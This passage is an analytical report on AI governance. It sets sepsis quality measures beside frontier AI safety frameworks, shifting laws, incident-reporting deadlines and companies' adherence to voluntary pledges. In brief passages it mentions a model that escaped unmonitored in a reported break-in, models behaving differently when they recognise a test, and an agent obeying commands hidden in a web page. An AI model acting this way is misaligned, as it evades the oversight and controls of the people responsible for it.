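McCoy and colleagues measured alerts but did not measure patients' health. The Clickbusters results also don't establish that clinicians pay more attention when fewer alerts are useless, although that is a reasonable thing to think. The wider evidence is limited too. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, the main proposals for reducing alert fatigue, including severity tiers and software that learns which alerts to suppress, have proved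 feasible only in single-site studies.

### When a quality measure and a guideline disagree

Sepsis care is an example of a binding measure and professional advice covering the same decision. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In its most severe form, septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, but many patients who seem to have it have something else.

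The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort by medical specialists that began in 2004, included two "bundles" of treatment steps in its 2008 guidelines. *Severe sepsis bundles* (Khan and Divatia, 2010) describes one with seven steps to complete within six hours and another with four to complete within 24. CMS later based its SEP-1 measure on the campaign's bundle and required hospitals to report how often they complied.

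The measure and the guidelines then diverged. SEP-1 gives hospitals three hours to start antibiotics once a patient meets its criteria for severe sepsis, with or without shock. The campaign's 2021 guidelines recommended antibiotics within one hour for patients with shock or probable sepsis. For patients with possible sepsis but no shock, the guidelines advised doctors to investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if still concerned. If infection was unlikely, the guidelines suggested holding off on antibiotics and watching the patient.

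For a patient in shock, the guideline is stricter than SEP-1, so a hospital that gives antibiotics within an hour satisfies both. The two can conflict when a patient meets SEP-1's criteria but the doctor thinks there is probably no infection. Waiting follows the guideline but may count against the hospital under SEP-1. Treating everyone within an hour would meet every deadline, but it would give antibiotics to people who don't need them, causing side effects for those patients and more resistant bacteria for everyone else. The Infectious Diseases Society of America has argued for limiting SEP-1 to septic shock for similar reasons.

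In this medical example, applying the strictest rule fails because choosing the shortest deadline doesn't settle a disagreement about which cases count. The same problem arises in reporting AI incidents.

Hospitals have tried to catch sepsis early with alerts. Clinicians at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that these alerts were rarely accurate and rarely gave them new information. They also wanted alerts for critical conditions such as sepsis to miss very few cases, even if that meant false alarms. Both views make sense, but it is hard to design an alert that satisfies both.

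An early study, *The impact of compliance with 6-hour and 24-hour sepsis bundles*, followed 101 patients at two English teaching hospitals that had adapted the campaign's bundles. Staff completed the six-hour bundle for 52% of the patients. Of those, 23% died, compared with 49% of the others. *Sepsis Bundle Adherence Is Associated with Improved Survival* (Milano, Desai and colleagues, 2018) found a much smaller difference among 4,582 patients at three Los Angeles hospitals. Mortality was 17.9% when staff followed the bundle and 20.4% when they did not.

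Neither study assigned patients to treatment at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* examined this problem in 590 patients. Doctors were less likely to comply with SEP-1 when patients had many other illnesses, had no fever, were confused or were in shock. Compliance was associated with lower mortality, but the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such differences.

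Suppose, for example, that 10% of straightforward patients and 30% of complicated ones die, whether or not staff follow the bundle. If 80% of the patients who get the full bundle are straightforward, compared with 50% of the other patients, then 14% of the first group and 20% of the second will die. The bundle will appear to prevent six deaths per 100 patients even though it has no effect on deaths.

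SEP-1 could still be useful despite the adjusted result, because the study was small. It had 590 patients in total, and researchers would need nearly 4,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Los Angeles. The result does weaken the case for judging hospitals by their compliance rates, which matters more now that CMS is moving SEP-1 from payment for reporting to payment for performance. A hospital could lose money just because it treats more complicated patients.

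All-or-nothing scoring makes compliance harder to interpret. Khan and Divatia explain that a hospital complies with a bundle only if it achieves every goal, and that nobody knows how much each goal contributes. A missed blood test therefore counts the same as a missed antibiotic. If staff complete each of seven steps 95% of the time, independently of the others, they complete all seven for only 70% of patients.

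Studies of AI standards could be confounded in the same way. A developer whose models are well below every capability threshold will find it easy to follow its framework completely, and its models will probably cause little harm. Somebody comparing it with a developer at the frontier might credit the framework for the lower harm, when the cause was that its models were less capable.

### Where the comparison breaks down

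The Los Angeles study included more than 800 deaths, enough to detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points. AI developers are trying to prevent catastrophes and hope to have no cases, so they have to judge their controls by substitutes such as test scores and near misses. Researchers still disagree about SEP-1 even after counting deaths, so a developer should be modest about what it concludes from its compliance records.

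Hospitals can also rely on licensed professionals. Letting a doctor override a software alert is often sensible because the doctor has years of training, has usually examined the patient and can lose the right to practise for serious misconduct. No comparable licence exists for the people who evaluate frontier models or decide on releases, so an AI company that allows similar overrides needs other protections, such as a recorded reason for each override and a reviewer with no stake in the launch.

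Change is also slower in hospitals than at AI companies. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign issued its 2008 guidelines four years after its launch, and Brigham and Women's took months to update its alerts to match a new policy on contrast dye for scans. Anthropic has revised its voluntary policy several times in a single year. A hospital panel can spend a year adapting a guideline and expect to use the result for several more years. If an AI company took a year to adapt a standard, both the standard and the model it was meant for might be replaced before the work was finished.

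Silent mode also works better for hospitals than it would for AI developers. An infection behaves the same whether or not an alert system is running, so a month of silent testing is a fair guide to how the system will perform the next month. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and people who want to misuse it will look for weaknesses the test didn't cover.

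## How does internal practice keep up when standards change?

Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 134 days, between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to its changelog. The policy's first two versions were almost thirteen months apart. The numbering (3.0 to 3.4) suggests that only 3.0 was a major rewrite, but staff have to read every version to find out whether it changes their work.

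Lawmakers change deadlines as well as rules. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, less than three months before many of them were due to start. According to Dhiman, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The same package added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, effective 2 December 2026. The postponement covers only high-risk uses, so frontier developers get no extra time to meet their duties on general-purpose models.

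A repeal can also remove the reason for a control. Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. A company that had adopted either one mainly for that defence now has to check whether the new law still offers it.

Developers tracking these changes have to pick out the relevant ones. State legislators had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 states by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Many of the laws that passed concern matters such as hiring or deepfakes and have little to do with testing frontier models.

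### The federal framework

Federal policy has given developers the least warning. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to develop a framework for early access to the most advanced models. Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

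Ten days later, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the government used the export control directive described earlier to force Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default".

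Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, agrees and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The events of June support this view, since two leading developers restricted their models within a month without a published rule to consult.

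The argument on the other side is mostly legal. The order creates no licence, and the legal site Just Security argues that the courts would immediately block a permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. But officials used a different power against Anthropic, and they may use it again. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government will likely impose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody has stated which agency judges the companies or what counts as failure. A developer planning a launch should probably assume that officials can delay it, even without a licensing requirement.

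Agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October, and no public version seems to have appeared since.

Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot split the framework into obligations or put it in a crosswalk. The missing text also leaves the timing of the external evaluation control described earlier uncertain. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, so if outside evaluators and the government examine a model at the same time, both could finish within a month. But if outside evaluators count as "trusted partners", they may have to wait until the government has finished, and the two reviews could take 58 days in total. Conner also lists as an open question whether developers may share models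 with foreign governments. If they may not, the framework could conflict directly with the European Commission's power to request access to a model.

A second federal standard followed within weeks. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, but it has already affected what companies do. When OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its labs in November, it said this also supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro.

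CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the dates came later, when the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee at each company "will aim" to meet by the same day, which is a weaker promise. The accord's auditor may not also satisfy Illinois from 2028, because it monitors model safety and not compliance with the company's own framework.

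Congress could replace the voluntary scheme with a binding one. A bill introduced on 10 November, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy without them if the agency missed its deadline. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January unless it passes first. A company can note the 60-day maximum for planning, but writing a control for it would be premature.

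### How OpenAI outgrew its own framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its own Preparedness Framework because the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and to OpenAI's finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cyber capability.

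The break-in showed that OpenAI had misjudged when the danger would arise. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained. Staff had used the framework mainly to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, but this model did its damage before anyone had to make that decision.

OpenAI changed its practice before revising the document. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra until the model's workloads met stricter security controls, Infosecurity Magazine reported. From the same day, it required new monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI also required this monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, paused about two weeks of such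 training and put its largest planned run on hold.

The new framework does not appear to be out as of early December. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the existing framework to confirm that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, offers initial guidelines for the safety documentation that should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and says the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 5 November, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So about eleven weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI was still rating models on the old scale while protecting them under newer rules.

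It was right not to wait for the document, since waiting could leave a dangerous training run unmonitored while a committee settles the wording. But the longer a company works without the final document, the harder it is for staff and outsiders to tell which rules are in force. A dated list of interim rules would help.

Rewriting the Preparedness Framework could also cause problems for OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which relies on one of its appendices and shares its biological and chemical thresholds. If the new version drops or renumbers the appendix, the legal document's references to it will be wrong. If the thresholds change, one set of test results may no longer work for both documents. Before publishing the new version, OpenAI can prevent these problems by listing every passage in each document that depends on the other.

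### Reviews by date and by event

OpenAI promises to assess its whole Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months, considering changes in law, new model capabilities, incidents elsewhere in the industry and new standards. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It publishes material changes to the framework, with reasons, in a changelog within 30 days.

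OpenAI revises a model's report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because further training has made the model more capable or a serious incident has occurred. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. When it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. This record is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because staff can watch for those conditions without reopening the whole assessment.

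*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) recommends that standards define in advance what a company can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing, and which changes call for a formal reassessment. Without such rules, the people who want to launch an update may also decide that it is too small to test.

A yearly review is too infrequent to be a company's only way of catching changes to standards. The EU postponement came 87 days before the old deadline, so a yearly review held on a random day would have had a 24% chance of catching it in time. For the accord's end-of-December milestones, announced 28 days ahead, the chance is 8%. Missing a new duty is worse than missing a postponement, because the company breaks the duty rather than just preparing too early.

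Somebody therefore has to keep a calendar between reviews. A large American developer's might now include:

| Date | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord: internal team and external auditor in place |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord: minimum standards for internal controls |
| About 1 February 2027 | Federal task force reports on AI's risks and opportunities |
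| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and outside audit duties |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk AI built into products |

The February date comes from counting the 120 days given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) from the task force's announcement on 4 October. If OpenAI counts the year for its own assessment from the start of SB 53, that assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws take effect the same day, so it would help staff to finish the assessment early enough to act on its findings before then.

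Even the search terms need maintenance. Since federal agencies switched to "super intelligence", an automatic search for "artificial intelligence" could miss new guidance.

### Controls that are cheap to change

Dhiman's merged scheme is designed to limit the work each change causes. It sorts controls into eight domains, such as data governance, human oversight and monitoring after release. These domains should stay the same when a law changes. The regional add-ons described earlier hold local details, such as dates and recipients, as separate settings. The crosswalk is a machine-readable file under version control, so staff can see what changed and when.

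Stable categories make it easier to change a rule they already cover, but they can also make a new kind of rule easier to overlook. The EU's May 2026 package includes both kinds of change. It moves a deadline by 16 months, which only requires a company to change a date. Its new bans are harder to place because Dhiman's table of domains does not cite Article 5, the part of the AI Act that contains prohibitions. A company could handle the bans under risk assessment, but someone would have to decide to do so.

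Definitions are harder to put into settings than numbers are. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October for incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies define a "control incident" as one where an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. The same event could still be a reportable cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice. A company that adopts the new definition therefore has to compare it with each of its existing ones. The agencies did save companies some work by linking the practices to controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many security teams already use.

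### From 15 days to 72 hours

Suppose a large developer has so far reported critical safety incidents only to California, within 15 days. On 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois begin to require reports within 72 hours. The company wants one rule for all three states (its European duties stay separate). Its control reads: "The incident lead reports each qualifying incident to every responsible office within the current time limit." Staff can keep this wording and change only the settings, such as the list of offices and the time limit.

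| Setting | Until 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offices | California | California, New York, Illinois |
| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | Discovery | Discovery or reasonable belief, whichever comes first |
| Definition of an incident | SB 53's | The same, since the three laws share it |

Editing the table takes minutes, but the company may not be able to prepare a report within the new limit. Suppose that in its last drill, staff spent four days investigating, lawyers took two days to review the report, and an executive signed it a day later. Those seven days would have met the old limit with more than a week to spare, but they would exceed the new one by four days.

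The company therefore has to reorganise the work. Staff could send a short first report and add their findings later. They could also involve a lawyer from the start and appoint a deputy who can sign at weekends. They would need the deputy immediately, because 1 January 2027 is a Friday. If staff form a reasonable belief at noon that day, the report is due at noon on Monday.

If a company discovered an incident on 30 December, between the two versions, California's deadline would be 14 January, and lawyers would have to decide whether the New York and Illinois duties apply to something the company already knew about. The company could avoid that question by reporting to all three states within 72 hours of the discovery, by 2 January.

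The company should keep a record of its old settings. If an auditor finds in 2028 that a report from November 2026 took ten days, they need to see that the limit was 15 days at the time. Each incident record should therefore include the version of the rule that staff applied.

A developer may not need to revise its published framework when standards change. In its framework, OpenAI promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines" without giving a number, so it doesn't have to revise the document whenever a legislature changes a deadline, though readers have to look up the deadlines themselves. A company that had written "15 days" would have to correct it and, if the change was material, publish a justification.

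### Comparing results across versions

The same change could immediately make the company's record look worse. Suppose its last ten reports took 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 14 days. All ten met the old limit, but only three would meet the new one. A director who saw the share of timely reports fall from 100% to 30% might think staff had become slower. If the company records how many hours each report took, and not just whether it was late, it can calculate the share under both limits and show that the drop came from the new limit.

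Changes to model evaluations cause the same problem, and it is often harder to repair. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models were, although recent models had reached "medium" risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk. Harmful manipulation returned 13 months later in the Frontier Governance Framework, but without tiers. The ratings alone therefore cannot show whether OpenAI's models have become more manipulative since 2025.

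Merging two ratings does less damage if the company has kept the raw scores, because anyone can reapply the old cutoff later. After a company drops a test, staff can fill the gap in results only by running the test on the models they skipped, which may no longer exist.

When a company replaces a test, it can connect the two series by running both tests on the same models for a while. Suppose the old test has an alarm level of 65%, and three models give these results:

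| Model | Old test | New, harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 32% |
| C | 60% | 44% |

Ten points on the old test correspond to twelve on the new one, so the alarm level should move to about 50%. If the next model, D, scores 52% on the new test, it should go to the experts. A company that kept the old alarm level of 65% would pass D, and would keep passing models until they reached the equivalent of 77.5% on the old test. Someone who compared D's 52% with C's 60% on the old test might wrongly conclude that the models were getting less capable.

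Real results would be less tidy than those in the example. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that laboratories report how much their results vary between runs and hardware configurations, and a company needs those figures to tell whether a gap between two tests is real. If the models rank differently on the two tests, the tests probably measure different abilities and no conversion will work. The example also extrapolates slightly beyond model C, the strongest model to take both tests, so it would be sensible to give model D the old test as well.

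Developers need to start running the new test alongside the old one before the old one becomes too easy. Once every new model scores 99% on the old test, it can no longer distinguish between them, so its scores can't be matched to scores on the new test. Unlike hospitals, which can't treat last year's patients again, developers can keep an old model and retest it. They also need to keep the old prompts, tools and grading program, since a change in any of these can change the score.

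Human uplift studies are much harder to repeat. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from drifting. If each new model were compared with the tools available at the time, it might add only a little to the last, and none would ever cross the threshold. But every year it gets harder to find a control group that works as people did in 2021, when search engines did not answer questions with AI. Because the baselines differ, one company's results also do not transfer directly to the other.

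Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on comparable measurements over several years. A model can reach it if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier pace is the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year, and double the pace multiplies it by 81. If Anthropic replaced its capability tests partway through without running the old and new ones side by side for a time, a harder test could hide the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

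Companies can also apply old and new thresholds to the same models. When OpenAI publishes its new Preparedness Framework, it could rate Astra and GPT-6 Cyber under both versions. If both models stayed at Critical, the highest level, readers would know that the cyber threshold had not become much looser. If either dropped, OpenAI would have to explain why a model it had rated Critical in 2026 no longer was.

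## Do developers keep to voluntary standards?

A company can update its controls every time a standard changes and still fail to carry them out. A regulator can fine the company if the standard is a law, but a company follows a voluntary standard only if it wants to, and adopting a safeguard often costs a company more than it gains.

### Who pays for a safeguard and who benefits

Suppose five companies are each considering a safeguard that costs $30 million a year. Each company that adopts it cuts the industry's expected losses by $50 million, because an accident at one company would bring lawsuits and harsh new rules for all of them. If the benefit is spread evenly, each company gains $10 million for every company that adopts the safeguard.

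In an invented example, each of five companies can adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter $30 million and earns all five companies $10 million each. A company that adopts it alone loses $20 million. If all five adopt it, each gains $20 million, but a company that leaves the work to the other four gains $40 million. Each company therefore does best by not adopting, whatever the others do, although all five would be better off if everyone adopted. The example leaves out harm to the public. Preventing that harm makes the safeguard more valuable to society but no more profitable for the companies.

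The calculation changes if adopting a standard brings a company some other benefit worth more than $20 million a year, which could include a better reputation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Customers might also prefer a careful supplier, but there is little evidence that they do. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented one set of safety grades as a question about vendor governance, but that doesn't show that any buyer switched suppliers.

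The prospect of later legislation may be the strongest incentive. Anthropic (2026) writes that it hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy would prompt similar policies elsewhere and inform legislation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU have since built rules around such documents. In the example, a company that adopts the safeguard alone loses $20 million a year, but gains $20 million a year if its practice becomes law for all five companies. It also has less to change than its rivals when the law takes effect.

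Companies do sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But neither case shows what a company does when a safeguard is expensive, customers would not notice its absence, and nothing has yet gone wrong.

### Scores on the White House pledges

The most systematic study of whether companies kept their promises examines eight commitments that the White House secured in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models with outside experts, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do.

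In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the commitment to "empower" trust and safety teams.

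The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the evidence cut-off.

Scores also varied by commitment, roughly as incentives would suggest. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Companies averaged only 17% for protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. Only Anthropic showed it had a programme to detect insider threats. Companies averaged 34% for offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is misleading because half of the companies made no such models, and most of those got full marks without doing anything.

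A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that had excellent security but kept the details secret, perhaps for good reason, would score zero on protecting its weights. Some of the companies barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But every indicator for weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something without making their weights easier to steal.

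The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues took the companies' documents at face value and gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also do not show that the pledges changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, and the first seven signatories scored higher than the next eight. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. To separate the effect of signing from these earlier differences, they would need to know what each company did before 2023.

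### Frameworks promised at Seoul

Compliance with the Seoul commitments of 2024 is easier to judge, because one of the promises was to publish a safety framework. A signatory without a public framework has broken that promise, even if it is careful in private.

The frameworks were due by February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge. Later that year, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then (40%), including all three Chinese ones, had no framework, which is the part of the pledge that is easiest to check.

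Developers that publish a framework also may not follow it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded specific thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues cite the xAI case as an example of something their scores cannot measure. They rated the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm commitments more credit than statements about what a company "may" do. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably by adopting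 what is already in other companies' frameworks.

These percentages measure what the companies promised, so a company that promised a great deal and did none of it would score well. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

The study shows how hard it would be to catch a company breaking its word. If a framework says the company "may" invite outside testers, the company complies whether or not it invites any. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Some wording also became looser over time. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to "may notify". Google DeepMind had a threshold that gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and replaced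 it with one about accelerating progress from "historical rates".

Looser wording can improve a company's record without any change in conduct. Suppose a company keeps eight of ten firm promises, for a score of 80%. If it rewrites the two it broke as things it may do, only the eight it kept still count, and its score rises to 100%. A study of adherence therefore has to track changes to the promises as well as the company's conduct.

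### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 is the newest independent rating of the companies' overall practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence collected up to 3 June. Each reviewer graded the areas that matched their expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

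The table shows these grades alongside the results of the two earlier studies for companies that appear in at least two of the three sources. A dash means the study did not cover the company.

| Company | White House pledges kept, on public evidence to 2024 | Strength of framework, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
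| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| Inflection | 37% | None published | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | – | None published | D- |
| Mistral AI | – | None published | F |

Companies rank in a similar order in all three columns, with OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be, because all three rely heavily on what companies publish. A company that documents its work well will tend to do well in each.

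The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor practice from poor transparency, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. Some of its indicators also reflect its own aims. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, came last. It told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

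The institute found that no company had run a human uplift study on the flagship model it assessed. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had used the model widely before external testing finished.

The reviewers were most critical of promises to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. California and the EU have rules in force, but both leave each company to define the level of danger at which it would stop.

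A newer rating tests the models directly, so a company cannot improve its result by publishing more documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But the rating does not measure whether the company tested its model before release or protected the weights.

### Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors

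Anthropic's retreat drew the most attention because other developers had based their policies on Anthropic's. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026 and has since been revised, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

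The gap between Anthropic's own promises and its recommendations for the industry is wider for more dangerous models. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections and expected to meet its industry recommendations. For models that could help experts create something far worse than past catastrophes, it recommended security strong enough to stop most states from stealing the weights, but itself promised to extend its existing protections to more uses and share its findings on the most likely threats with policymakers.

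An appendix to the policy described three situations in which Anthropic's conduct would depend on its competitors. The first two applied to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined for now as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
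| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that most worried Anthropic. The second commitment is also easy to avoid, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do is 41%. Anthropic conceded that it often would not know which situation applied.

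Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. It also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory study was inconclusive, and by the time such studies end, stronger models are available. Finally, Anthropic wrote that some of the highest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments, which had moved slowly.

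The company also said the old approach had worked in one respect, because having to meet its own standard pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. It put the full set of protections in place in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a voluntary rule can change behaviour when the burden is manageable.

Williams and Freund were critical of version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They point out that the old promise was always conditional. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then either falling behind or using the footnote. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which explain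 why the company went ahead with a model.

However, they note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow. Under version 3.0, it started from weaker safeguards and would raise them if competitors raised theirs or if it had a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because under the new rule uncertainty favours weaker safeguards instead of stronger ones.

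Critics of the change argue that a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it binds the company when pausing would hurt it. If the promise lapses whenever a rival is less careful, they say, it gives no protection in the competitive race it was written for. Williams and Freund report that some people also felt misled, because Anthropic had let them believe the old promise was binding. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and the institute recommended reversing it.

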